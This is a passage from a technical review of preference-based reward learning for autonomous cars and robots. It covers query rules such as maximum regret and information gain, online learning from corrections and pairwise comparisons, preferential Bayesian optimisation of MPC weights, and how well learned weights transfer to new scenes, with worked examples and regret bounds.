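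Someone has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a real passenger's time. The value of a bit to the passenger also varies, because it might determine whether the car overtakes or only distinguish between weights that lead to the same drive.

### Maximum regret

Choosing questions by information gain may lead the system to ask about the difference between weights such as (5, 3, 2) and (4.5, 3.5, 2), even though both produce the same drive behind the tractor. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) therefore bases its rule for choosing questions on the planner's output.

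An example with 3,000 random sets of weights in a driving simulator illustrates this. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. Many different sets of weights evidently led to nearly the same path.

Their rule considers two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and the best trajectory for each, T₁ and T₂. It asks how bad it would be to drive T₁ if the person's true weights were w₂, and the reverse:

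r(w₁, w₂) = 1 − R(T₁, scored with w₂) ÷ R(T₂, scored with w₂)

score(T₁, T₂) = p(w₁) · p(w₂) · [r(w₁, w₂) + r(w₂, w₁)]

Here p is the posterior probability. This version of regret uses a ratio and equals one minus the relative reward. The system shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest score. If two sets of weights lead to the same trajectory, both relative rewards are 1 and the score is zero, however different the weights are. Multiplying by the probabilities keeps the system from asking about mistakes it is very unlikely to make.

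Suppose the three sets of weights in the tractor table are equally likely. Without the probabilities, the comparison between staying behind and overtaking at once scores 0.58. Waiting and then overtaking scores 0.17 against overtaking at once and 0.13 against staying behind. The system would first ask about staying behind versus overtaking at once, because confusing a cautious passenger with a hurried one would do the most harm.

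The rule doesn't include the person's uncertainty in its score, but it tends to produce easy questions anyway. If each trajectory is much worse under the weights that go with the other, a person with either set of weights will see a clear difference, though someone with weights in between may not.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over 10 questions, in 200 runs per task. Their path error is regret as a share of the optimum.

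| Simulated task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret | Mean probability of a correct answer (information gain / maximum regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | Similar after 10 questions | Similar after 10 questions | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Driving, more features | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | Mean and median near 0 after 8 questions | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Mean about 0.15 after 8 questions | Mean about 0.05 after 5 questions | 0.99 / 0.99 |

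In the simpler driving task, information gain produced more accurate weights than maximum regret, but the resulting drives were no better. With the mobile robot, both rules produced inaccurate weights, yet maximum regret usually led to the right path. These results support measuring the planner's behaviour instead of the accuracy of the weights. However, measuring path error somewhat favours maximum regret, because that rule is designed to reduce a similar quantity.

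In the driving tasks, information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, while maximum regret chose from 40,000 pairs of planned ones. Wilde and colleagues report that using planned trajectories for information gain made no difference in driving. With the mobile robot, random trajectories worked very badly for information gain, so both rules used planned ones.

Choosing comparisons by maximum regret requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any set of weights. If the planner returns a poor trajectory, the calculated regret will be wrong. Searching over all weights is a hard optimisation problem, so the researchers sampled 200 sets of weights, planned a trajectory for each, and searched among those.

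A more basic problem for transfer is that a system that measures regret only behind the tractor gives no priority to questions about weight differences that don't affect that drive, though they may matter at a roundabout. Choosing questions by information gain does reward learning about these differences, but the system can learn only about features that differ between the trajectories it shows.

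*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer decide which differences between rewards matter by choosing any measure of their similarity. For each possible answer to a question, the system draws two sets of weights from the posterior that answer would produce and measures how similar their rewards are. It then asks the question with the highest expected similarity. If the measure compares behaviour, differences that don't affect behaviour are ignored. The designer can also choose a measure that reflects a different setting from the one in the questions. The paper reports advantages over the previous best method with three similarity measures, for both linear and nonlinear rewards.

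### Asking in batches

The system can take longer to choose a question than a person takes to answer it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations, volume removal took an average of 79 seconds to produce each question for a driving task and 189 seconds for a swimming task. A person waiting at a screen would soon give up, and a question asked during a drive would arrive long after the situation had passed.

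The system can save time by choosing ten questions at once and updating the posterior only after all ten answers. This cut the average time per question to between 4 and 6 seconds in all five tasks. It also lets several people answer at the same time, if the aim is to learn what a group prefers. However, because the system chooses all ten questions before seeing any of the answers, a batch may contain ten versions of the same question.

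To avoid this, the system first picks the 200 highest-scoring questions from a pool of 500,000, then selects ten that differ from one another. Successive elimination, the best method overall, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten remain. The other methods either group the questions into ten clusters and take one from each, or take the ten with the highest scores.

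In a test with noisy simulated answers, choosing one question at a time needed the fewest questions to reach a given weight similarity. Successive elimination came next, and taking the top ten was the worst of the batch methods. With batches of ten, the theoretical limit on the number of questions is ten times higher, because the proof covers the worst case, in which nine questions in each batch remove no volume.

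In two other tasks, a lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot, the batch methods learned more from the same number of questions. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the one-at-a-time optimiser got stuck on poor questions in these tasks. The batch methods also saved time partly because they picked from a pool prepared in advance, while the slower method constructed each question from scratch. The 2019 information-gain experiments used a prepared pool without batching. Even so, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, still describe lost parallelisation and computing time as drawbacks of choosing questions actively.

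### Query rules since 2025

Most recent work still scores comparisons by information gain but changes the inputs to that score, such as the pool of candidate trajectories. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that random trajectories in a single scene rarely show the trade-offs that matter. Their system samples different sets of weights from the posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the most informative pair. It also searches for a scene that makes the pair more informative, for example by moving objects on a table or changing a road from grass to gravel.

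In tests with 10 simulated users, the correlation between the true rewards and those CRED learned reached 0.98 for a robot carrying coffee across a table and 0.91 for a delivery robot choosing a route. Both were higher than with the 2019 method in a fixed scene. But in the delivery task, random trajectories in randomly varied scenes were competitive with CRED, so variety alone may account for much of the benefit there. CRED also needs far more computation because it must plan many trajectories in every scene it considers.

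Another approach is to improve the distribution over weights from which questioning starts. Demonstrations can provide this prior, but a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may pay attention to the laptop and forget about the distance to people. The system then starts out overconfident in some weights and wastes its first questions correcting them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the demonstrated weights only for features that the person taught consistently. They use a flat prior for poorly taught features and push weights towards zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. When the system then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it focuses on the poorly taught features because their weights are the most uncertain.

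In simulations with a seven-joint arm, correcting the prior raised the reward of the best trajectories by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10, compared with the usual prior from demonstrations. The largest gain in any single setup was 30.8%, after 4 questions. Merker and colleagues also tried keeping the usual prior and scoring questions only by what they would reveal about the poorly taught features, but the system learned more slowly this way than with the corrected prior. If the system mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, however, the correction throws away good information.

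In simulations, telling people which features to look at helped at first, but performance later declined when only one feature had been poorly taught. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others.

For driving, *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) uses a model of human drivers, fitted to data, as a prior. In 10 simulated trials of 50 rounds each, the prior kept the comparisons within a range of reasonable driving styles. Without it, the system also tried extreme ones. Extreme styles matter little when people watch videos, but a passenger in a real car would have to sit through every style the system compares.

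*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested how many questions active selection can save in a simulated human–robot system. Random selection needed an estimated 958 questions to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%. Selecting by information gain needed 563, and Boundary Lookahead, a new rule that builds on information gain, needed 413. That is less than half as many as random selection, but still far more than most passengers would answer.

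*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) extends the controller of Krupa and colleagues with two rules for choosing comparisons. The first picks pairs from a fixed pool, favoring uncertain answers and varied trajectories. The second uses the controller learned so far to generate new pairs. With 20 comparisons chosen from the pool, the learned controller behaved much like one trained on 280. Its largest control action was about 10% higher on average across 200 test cases. With 20 rounds of generated pairs, the largest action was about 40% lower than with the 280 comparisons.

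Information gain is also harder to use with larger reward models, because it needs a posterior over the weights and a neural network may have thousands of them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains such a network on a few answers and records how its weights change. It then keeps the main directions of change and maintains a Gaussian posterior over those, which it updates after every answer. This makes active questioning feasible for rewards without hand-picked features, as long as the directions found at the start can represent the person's preferences.

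## Learning the weights while the vehicle or robot is in use

A car that learns from its own drives has to balance exploitation (driving by its current best weights) against exploration (driving differently in order to learn). It may never find better weights without exploring, but exploring a lot gives its passenger rides they dislike.

The earlier example with trajectories C and D shows how a person can lose reward whether or not the car experiments. After the person's first answer, the planner picked D, although someone with true weights of (0.5, 0.5) on progress and comfort would prefer C. If the car meets this scene every morning and always drives D, that person loses 0.05 on every drive. They never experience C, so no answer can correct the mistake. The car could drive C one morning and ask which ride was better. But the posterior gives a higher probability to weights of (0.2, 0.8),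 and a person with those weights would lose 0.16 on that ride and gain nothing.

Average regret measures how well a system handles this conflict over time:

average regret after T drives = (1/T) · sum over all drives of [R(best trajectory) − R(trajectory driven)]

All rewards use the person's true weights, and the scene can change from drive to drive. For the person with weights (0.5, 0.5), a car that always drives D has an average regret of 0.05, however long they own it. If the car instead drives D once, tries C, learns that C was better and stays with it, its average regret after 20 drives is 0.0025.

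Researchers call a method "no-regret" if its average regret approaches zero as the number of drives grows. Total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of drives. The average includes every drive, so a system that finds perfect weights after a hundred unpleasant drives will have a poor average for a long time.

### Learning from small corrections

One way around the conflict is to let the person do the exploring. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied this idea, called coactive learning, to a robot arm at a grocery checkout. The robot proposes the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights. The person either accepts it or supplies a slightly better one, for example by clicking on a lower-ranked trajectory in a list or by pushing the arm to a new position at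 one point of its path. They never have to show the best trajectory. The robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + φ(improved trajectory) − φ(proposed trajectory)

Suppose the current weights on progress and comfort are (0.8, 0.2). The robot proposes trajectory A, with features (1.0, 0.2), and the person replaces it with B, which has features (0.4, 0.9). The new weights are:

(0.8 + 0.4 − 1.0, 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2) = (0.2, 0.9)

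The weight on comfort rises because B is more comfortable than A, and the weight on progress falls because B is slower. B now scores 0.89 and A 0.38, so the robot would propose B next time.

In the scene with C and D, the robot would now propose D, which scores 0.64 against 0.45 for C. A person whose true weights are (0.5, 0.5) would replace D with C, and the weights would become (0.6, 0.6). These have the same ratio as the true weights, so the robot would choose correctly in both scenes. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows how a correction in one scene can repair an overshoot from another.

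The method does not need a posterior, a choice model or a query rule. It also does not track how certain the weights are, so a careless correction changes them as much as a careful one. However, as the weights grow, each new correction changes their ratio less.

### The regret bound and why the robot need not experiment

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, prove a limit on the average regret of this method. They assume that the person's true reward is linear in the robot's features and that corrections, on average, close some fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory:

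R(improved) ≥ R(proposed) + α · [R(best) − R(proposed)] − ξ

In the tractor scene, suppose the passenger's weights are (5, 3, 2) and the car proposes to stay behind, which has a reward of 6.7. The best trajectory has a reward of 7.3. A passenger who suggests overtaking at once, with a reward of 6.9, closes a third of the gap, so α is 1/3. The slack ξ covers corrections that fall short of this or make the trajectory worse. The bound is then:

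average regret ≤ 2C‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · sum of all ξ

Here w\* is the vector of the person's true weights, ‖w\*‖ is its length, and C is the maximum length of the feature vector. The first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Methods that receive the best trajectory in every round have bounds that shrink at the same rate.

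The second term doesn't shrink if people keep giving biased corrections. It also grows when a passenger finds a ride mediocre but doesn't bother to correct it, because that counts as a correction with slack. If the passenger never corrects anything, the second term equals the regret itself and the bound guarantees nothing.

Even with good corrections, the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. With two features between 0 and 1 and true weights of (0.5, 0.5), 2C‖w\*‖ is 2. If α is 1/3 and there is no slack, average regret is at most 6/√T. Regret in any round of this example cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information until after the 36th round, and it takes 3,600 rounds to guarantee an average of at most 0.1. Learning can be much faster than this worst case, and people who trained real robot arms gave about five corrections per task.

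The proof also explains why the robot doesn't have to experiment. It tracks two quantities as the corrections accumulate:

- The product w\* · w of the true and learned weights rises with each correction by exactly the reward the person gained from it.
- The length of w grows slowly. The robot proposed the trajectory with the highest score under its current weights, so the improved trajectory can't have scored higher. The update therefore never points in the direction of the current weights, and after T rounds their length is at most 2C√T.

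The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the total gain from all corrections is at most 2C√T‖w\*‖. The average gain per correction must therefore fall over time. Each gain is at least a fraction α of that round's regret, apart from slack, so the average regret must fall too.

The second step depends on the robot proposing its current best trajectory. If it deliberately proposed another one, the improved trajectory might score higher under the current weights, and the argument would no longer hold. The robot still gets new information, because each correction contains a trajectory it would not have chosen.

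The same step can fail in practice because Jain and colleagues' planner proposes the best of a limited set of sampled trajectories. Someone who moves the arm by hand may create a trajectory the planner never sampled, and it may score higher than the proposal.

The bound does not require successive scenes to be similar, which is encouraging for transfer. However, it limits only the average regret over all the scenes the robot meets, so the regret in the next unfamiliar scene can still be large.

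Corrections suit a robot arm better than a car. People using Jain and colleagues' system could watch the proposed movement in a simulator before the arm carried it out, so a bad proposal did little harm. A passenger in a moving car would have to take the wheel or brake, and would know that an overtake was too tight only after the car had done it. Jain and colleagues do suggest that a car could learn this way from a driver's steering.

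### Exploring by drawing weights from the posterior

If the person can only say which of two rides they preferred, the system has to produce both rides. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) draw two sets of rewards at random from the posterior. The system works out the best behaviour for each set and carries out both. The person then says which was better, and the system updates the posterior. The system also learns how its actions change the situation, whereas a planner for a car usually takes this from a vehicle model.

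The two draws often lead to different behaviour while the posterior is wide. As it narrows, both draws lead to the behaviour that is probably best, so exploration automatically decreases and eventually stops.

In the scene with C and D, the first two possible sets of weights favour C and the third favours D, so each draw leads to C with a probability of 0.44 and to D with a probability of 0.56. About half the time, the passenger gets one ride of each and can compare them. Otherwise they get the same ride twice, and the system learns nothing. A passenger with weights (0.5, 0.5) initially loses an average of 0.03 per ride, compared with 0.05 if the car always drove D. A more cautious passenger, with weights (0.2, 0.8), initially loses an average of 0.07 per ride, compared with zero if the car always drove D, because the car sometimes drives C in case the passenger prefers it.

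Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret in the long run grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is the number of steps taken. Average regret therefore approaches zero. Both trajectories count towards regret, even if the system runs one only to gather information.

The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, a reward summed over steps, and a probability of choosing a trajectory that rises linearly with its reward advantage rather than along the logistic curve. It covers only long-run behavior and gives no bound for the first twenty rides.

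In three simulated tasks, the method performed nearly as well as one that received the true numerical rewards, and clearly better than an earlier preference-based method. In one task, which offers a small reward that is easy to find and a large one that is hard to reach, most versions of the method did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues argue that accurate answers made it harder to get away from the small reward.

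*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) comes closer to the scores that motion planners use. It assumes the logistic choice model and a score that is linear in features of the whole trajectory, which can include the closest distance to another car. Its regret bound also holds after any number of rounds, not just in the long run. If the system already knows how its actions change the situation, total regret grows roughly with S · H · d · √T, where S is the number of possible situations, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, d is the number of features and T is now the number of rounds. The factor S is a problem for driving because the number of possible traffic arrangements is astronomically large.

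### Asking a question during the drive

A system can also drive by its current best estimate of the weights and interrupt the passenger only when an answer might change what it does next. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, tested this on a simulated highway. The car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and each question compares two of these actions. In one example, a slower car is in front and there is no room to move further left. An aggressive passenger might want to move right and overtake, while a more cautious one would rather slow down. The car has not yet learned which kind of passenger it has, so it asks the passenger to choose between the two actions.

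Before the car meets any passenger, the researchers train its driving program on many possible preferences for speed, lane, acceleration and following distance. The program can then estimate Q(a) for each preference, which is the total reward the passenger can expect if the car takes action a now and drives as well as possible afterwards. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the car's next choice:

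value(question) = E over answers { highest average Q after the answer } − highest average Q now

"Average" means the average over the current or updated posterior. The formula printed in the paper takes the highest Q for each set of weights and then averages. That order would make every question worth exactly zero, because the updated posteriors average out to the current one. The paper's description in words matches the order given here, which averages Q first and then takes the highest value.

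In the scene with C and D, we treat the two trajectories as the available actions. The car currently intends to drive D. The person will pick C with probability 0.44, and the car will then switch to C, whose expected reward will be 0.0038 higher than D's. If they pick D, nothing changes. Asking the question therefore raises the expected reward by 0.44 × 0.0038, or about 0.0017. If the person never made mistakes, the gain would be 0.042, about 25 times as much. The actual gain is much smaller because a single noisy answer barely moves the car's estimate past the point where it would switch.

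The car asks its most valuable question if the value exceeds a threshold c, and otherwise keeps driving. The stopping rule for questions asked in advance worked similarly but measured information in bits. Here both the value and the threshold are amounts of reward, so c can be read as the reward a passenger would give up to avoid a question. In practice, Myers and colleagues tried different thresholds until the car asked about as many questions as they wanted.

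The calculation makes two simplifications. It treats the average of the Q values as achievable, although each Q value assumes that the car will drive perfectly for one particular preference, and it won't be certain which preference is right. This overestimates future reward. The calculation also assumes that the car will ask no more questions on this drive, which underestimates future reward. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel out, because the car is likely to ask again where preferences disagree later on.

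Another limitation is that the value of an answer covers only the rest of the current drive, even though someone may own the car for years. If the scene with C and D came up on 250 mornings a year, an answer worth 0.0017 per drive would be worth about 0.4 over the year, and a threshold set for single drives would be far too high.

Myers and colleagues first used simulated users to compare the value-of-information rule with two others. Under the random rule, the system asks with a fixed probability and offers the two actions that currently look best. Under the uncertainty rule, it offers the same kind of pair but asks when the value of the best action is especially uncertain. On the highway, the value-of-information rule achieved a significantly higher average score than either, with fewer questions. Because more questions generally allow a better score, the researchers then varied how readily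 the system asked under each rule. The value-of-information rule had the best trade-off between questions and score, both on the highway and in a task where a robot arm pushes a block.

In the driving study, 22 people took part through a web page. They first gave their preferred lane, their preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and which of the two mattered more to them. Each person then answered questions during five simulated drives per rule, in random order and without knowing which rule was in use.

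| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from preferred speed (%) | 7.9 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated in consecutive steps | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

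The value-of-information rule had the best average on every measure. Its lead over the random rule was statistically significant for all five survey statements, but its lead over the uncertainty rule was significant for only one, that the car asked at the important points. People therefore noticed better timing, but the study doesn't establish that they preferred the resulting drive to the uncertainty rule's.

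For the other measures, the standard errors give a rough idea of how reliable the differences are. The rule's speed deviation was 7.9 ± 0.7, compared with 14.7 ± 2.2 for the uncertainty rule and 11.3 ± 1.6 for the random rule, so its lead over the uncertainty rule is fairly clear and its lead over the random rule less so. It clearly asked fewer questions than the uncertainty rule, but its lead of 0.6 questions over the random rule is small compared with the errors. Both differences in lane keeping are also small compared with the errors. The speed figures include only people who cared more about speed, and the lane figures only those who cared more about their lane, so each is based on fewer than 22 people.

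The uncertainty rule was also a weak baseline. Most of its questions repeated the previous one, which must have annoyed people and yielded little information. Simply banning repeats might have closed part of the gap.

Myers and colleagues assume that people answer instantly, but acknowledge that this is doubtful in city traffic. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 75 metres while a passenger takes three seconds to understand a question and choose an answer. By then, the gap in the right-hand lane may have closed. A late answer can still improve the posterior, since it is evidence of what the person would have wanted, but it can't help with the manoeuvre that made the question valuable. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting a few steps ahead which questions will become valuable and asking them early. The car would then sometimes ask about situations that never arise.

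The rule's choice model, which is close to the regret model of Knox and colleagues, has a related weakness. It assumes people judge "slow down" or "move right" by everything that will follow if the car drives perfectly from then on, but a passenger has only a moment to imagine those consequences. For a robot arm, where an action is a small change in several joint angles, Myers and colleagues expect people would need to see a simulation of both options.

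### Tuning a model predictive controller from whole rides

In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the passenger compares rides after completing them, so doesn't have to answer quickly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system that takes a lot of time or money to test. It models how good each setting is with a Gaussian process, uses the model to choose the next test, and updates the model with the result. The preferential version uses the person's preference between two tests instead of measured results.

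*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) applies this to the weights of an MPC planner. The planner minimises travel time plus weighted penalties on five features: speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, forward jerk, and sideways jerk. Travel time has a fixed weight, which sets the scale for the other five. Because useful weights can differ by orders of magnitude, the method searches over their base-10 exponents, so a step from 1 to 2 changes a weight from 10 to 100.

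This Gaussian process estimates from the planner's weights how much the passenger likes the resulting ride on the route where they tried it, whereas the mini-golf one rated shots by their features. The planner can use the chosen weights on other roads, but the model can't predict whether the passenger would still like them best there.

To choose two settings a and b for the next pair of rides, the method maximises the expected utility of the better one:

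score(a, b) = E[max{G(a), G(b)}]

G is how much the passenger likes a setting, which the car doesn't know. Suppose one setting is certain to have a G of 0.6 and another is equally likely to have 0.3 or 0.9. Both average 0.6, but if the car tries both, the better ride has an expected G of 0.75, compared with 0.6 if it uses the first setting twice. The rule therefore favors uncertain settings, but only those that might turn out to be good. An information-gain rule might also try a setting that the passenger will almost certainly hate, if their answer would reveal enough about the weights.

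Even so, the researchers found that tuning more than three weights in this way took an impractical number of rides. They therefore gave the system prior information from 22 recorded laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track, on which skilled drivers had driven either comfortably or quickly. They used four of the five driving styles in the recordings to build a statistical model of how people drive at each point of the track. This model serves as a virtual decision-maker that always selects the more probable of two simulated laps.

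The virtual decision-maker rated 3,125 combinations of weights, which form more than 4.8 million pairs. The researchers kept only the 243 pairs with the largest differences. From these pairs, the system learns which regions to avoid without fixing in advance which setting is best. The system also treats the virtual answers as much noisier than the passenger's, so the passenger can overrule them.

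The fifth driving style served as the simulated passenger. In the run the researchers describe in detail, ordinary preferential optimisation needed about 60 rounds to find a setting as good as one the informed version tried in its first round. Each round takes two laps, so 60 rounds is about 120 laps, or almost 290 kilometres. The ordinary version then settled on a worse setting. The informed version was also consistently better across five runs of each, and another established preference-based method did no better than the ordinary version.

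These curves show simple regret, the regret of the best ride so far. It never rises and ignores every bad ride along the way, so it is a poor measure of what the passenger experiences. The researchers therefore also examined every lap the system tried. The recorded driving mostly kept the system from trying extreme styles, including excessive speeds, needlessly slow corners, and combinations of hard braking or acceleration with sharp cornering that drivers usually avoid. Avoiding these may matter more to a passenger than reaching the best setting sooner.

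In a follow-up, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, use the virtual ratings as numbers and not just as answers to comparisons. Their more reliable version splits the passenger's liking into two parts:

liking for a setting = rating from typical human driving + personal correction

The system learns the first part from 100 simulated trials and the second from the passenger's comparisons. Without the simulated trials, the system needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to reach the regret that the combined method had before its first human answer. A second version, which estimates how closely the two kinds of data agree, was less consistent over the five runs. That agreement was hard to estimate from so few answers.

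The simulated passengers in both studies bias the results in the method's favour, because they and the virtual decision-maker both judge a ride by how closely it matches a recorded human driver on the same track. A real passenger may want a ride unlike any recorded driver's, such as a very timid one. The system can learn such a preference from the passenger's own answers, but the head start would be smaller and might even bias the system away from what the passenger wants.

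*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same order of steps theoretically, first using demonstrations to narrow the search and then asking an expert to compare trajectories. It aims to determine how much the demonstrations improve the regret bound of the second stage.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

Another way to protect the passenger is to restrict what the system compares. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) compares each trajectory from the learning system with one from a fixed reference policy, which could be a controller that engineers have already approved. A passenger would know one of the two rides in advance, though the other could still be unpleasant. The answers can come from several imperfect sources, as long as their total deviation stays within a budget.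 The paper gives an upper bound on regret and a lower bound that no method can beat, and the two grow in the same way with the number of rounds and the size of the budget.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change only within limits. Its MPC planner learns how much a passenger cares about speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness, while the weight on collision risk stays fixed. A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and replaces the command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road.

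The system is meant to read the passenger's emotions during each ride instead of asking questions. It assumes that the passenger prefers the ride with the higher average emotion score. After every eight rides, it picks informative pairs from the rides so far, updates the posterior and drives using the average weights. It never drives badly on purpose to learn, so it relies on changes in traffic and in the weights to produce different rides. It picks pairs by volume removal, which is known to favour nearly identical rides. This can still happen because the system excludes only pairs with practically identical features.

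Mo and colleagues tested the system on a simulated three-lane highway with three invented passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. Each of the nine combinations had 256 one-minute learning rides, or more than four hours of driving. The average emotion score on separate test rides improved in seven of the nine.

The worst result came from a passenger who enjoys speed but reacts extremely badly once motion sickness passes a threshold. For the most susceptible version of this passenger, the average score fell from 0.75 to −33. In one of the four test rides, motion sickness stayed above the threshold for 7.75 seconds. A weighted penalty still allows more sickness in exchange for more speed, and no weight guarantees that sickness will stay below a given level. This kind of preference needs a constraint, which the learning method doesn't provide.

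No collision occurred in the 2,304 learning rides, and the supervisor replaced 1.6% of the commands. A version without the acceleration feature had one collision in the same number of rides. The supervisor depends on predictions of what other cars will do. On 34 learning steps, it found no safe command and chose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest.

The emergency measures also caused some rough driving. The car exceeded its normal motion limits on 86 of roughly 550,000 learning steps and on 20 test steps. Most of these cases occurred when the optimiser failed to find a valid plan and the car switched to a simple fallback. The rest occurred during the supervisor's interventions. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 metres per second squared, more than five times the limit of 2.2. Mo and colleagues conclude that the fallback and the supervisor must both obey the motion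 limits before anyone uses the system in a real car.

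## Proofs and simulations of transfer to new scenes

With simulated users, researchers can plan with the learned weights in any number of new scenes and calculate the regret. Many studies instead report the reward in the scene where the system asked its questions, or the weight similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true weights w:

weight similarity = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ · ‖w‖)

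It equals 1 if the learned weights have exactly the right ratios. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that neither number reliably predicts how well the weights will work elsewhere. Their example of the robot on curved paths, with true weights of (0.5, 0.5), illustrates this:

| Estimate | Weight similarity | Relative reward, first goal | Relative reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
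| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Someone who tested both estimates only on the first goal would keep the one that does worse on the second.

### Why a small change in weights can change the whole plan

The score of any one trajectory changes smoothly with the weights, but the planner's choice among trajectories can change abruptly. In the tractor scene, suppose the weights on clearance and smoothness are 3.6 and 2.6. With a weight of 3.7 on progress, the car stays behind the tractor. With 3.9, it waits and then overtakes. The two sets of weights have a similarity of 0.9997, yet for a passenger whose true weights are (5, 3, 2), the reward rises from 6.7 to 7.3. Raising the weight on progress from 3.9 to 7.7 doesn't change the chosen trajectory, although the similarity between those sets is only 0.95.

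The same thing happens when the planner can choose from a continuous range of paths. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that, over a range of weights, takes the tightest path around the longer side of an obstacle. Once the weight on path length is high enough, it switches to the shorter side. These jumps occur at different weights in different scenes because they depend on which paths are available in each scene. When the researchers plotted reward against the estimated weights for their two goals, the curves had very little in common.

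### What the two theorems prove

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first theorem is that regret has no upper limit when weight similarity is below 1, however close to 1 it is. Their second is that a set of weights with a high relative reward in the training scene can have one arbitrarily close to zero in a test scene. In an extreme case, where the training road is so narrow that the car can only follow a tractor, every set of weights has a relative reward of 100%, including weights that would be terrible on a motorway.

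Both theorems describe the worst scene that could exist, and the first needs scenes in which the features can take enormous values. A short calculation shows what happens if they can't. The planner prefers its chosen trajectory under w′, so w′ · (φ_best − φ_chosen) is at most zero. Subtracting it from the regret therefore can't make the result smaller:

regret = w · (φ_best − φ_chosen) ≤ (w − w′) · (φ_best − φ_chosen) ≤ ‖w − w′‖ · ‖φ_best − φ_chosen‖

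Suppose both weight vectors have length 1 and there are four features, each between 0 and 1. At a similarity of 0.98, the first factor is 0.2 and the second is at most 2, so the regret can't exceed 0.4. That is a lot when a perfect trajectory would score between 1 and 2, but the limit shrinks as the weights improve.

Relative reward has no such guarantee. Suppose a passenger cares only about progress, with true weights (1, 0), and a system has learned (0.98, 0.20). The similarity is again 0.98. If the only options have features (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), the planner picks the second, which is worth nothing to the passenger. The relative reward is zero, but the regret is only 0.1 because the first option was worth only 0.1.

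### How well one scene predicts another

Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations with three planning problems to see what happens outside such constructed cases. In the first, a mobile robot weighs path length, jerk and closeness to people. The second is a driving simulation with four features that many earlier studies also used. In the third, a robot arm serves drinks, and eight features describe which drink it picks and how it moves over a plate and a stove.

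For each problem, they drew 100 random sets of weights, each weight between 0 and 1. They picked some of these sets as the true weights of simulated users and treated all 100 as possible estimates. Repeating this 40 times gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table shows the average correlations. A Pearson correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, while a rank correlation of 1 only means both measures put the estimates in the same order.

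| | Mobile robot | Driving | Serving arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity and relative reward, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weight similarity and relative reward, rank | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Relative reward in training and test scenes, Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Relative reward in training and test scenes, rank | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Lowest and highest training-to-test Pearson | −0.50 to 0.97 | −0.57 to 0.90 | −0.21 to 1.00 |

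Weight similarity predicted reward poorly in all three problems. Reward in the training scene predicted reward in the test scene well for the arm, where the median Pearson correlation was 0.91, but only weakly for the mobile robot. The paper also describes the training-to-test correlations for driving as weak, which fits the Pearson value of 0.48 but not the rank correlation of 0.76. The rank correlation matters more for choosing between two sets of weights. Weights that did better in one driving scene usually did better in another, though the size of the advantage was hard to predict.

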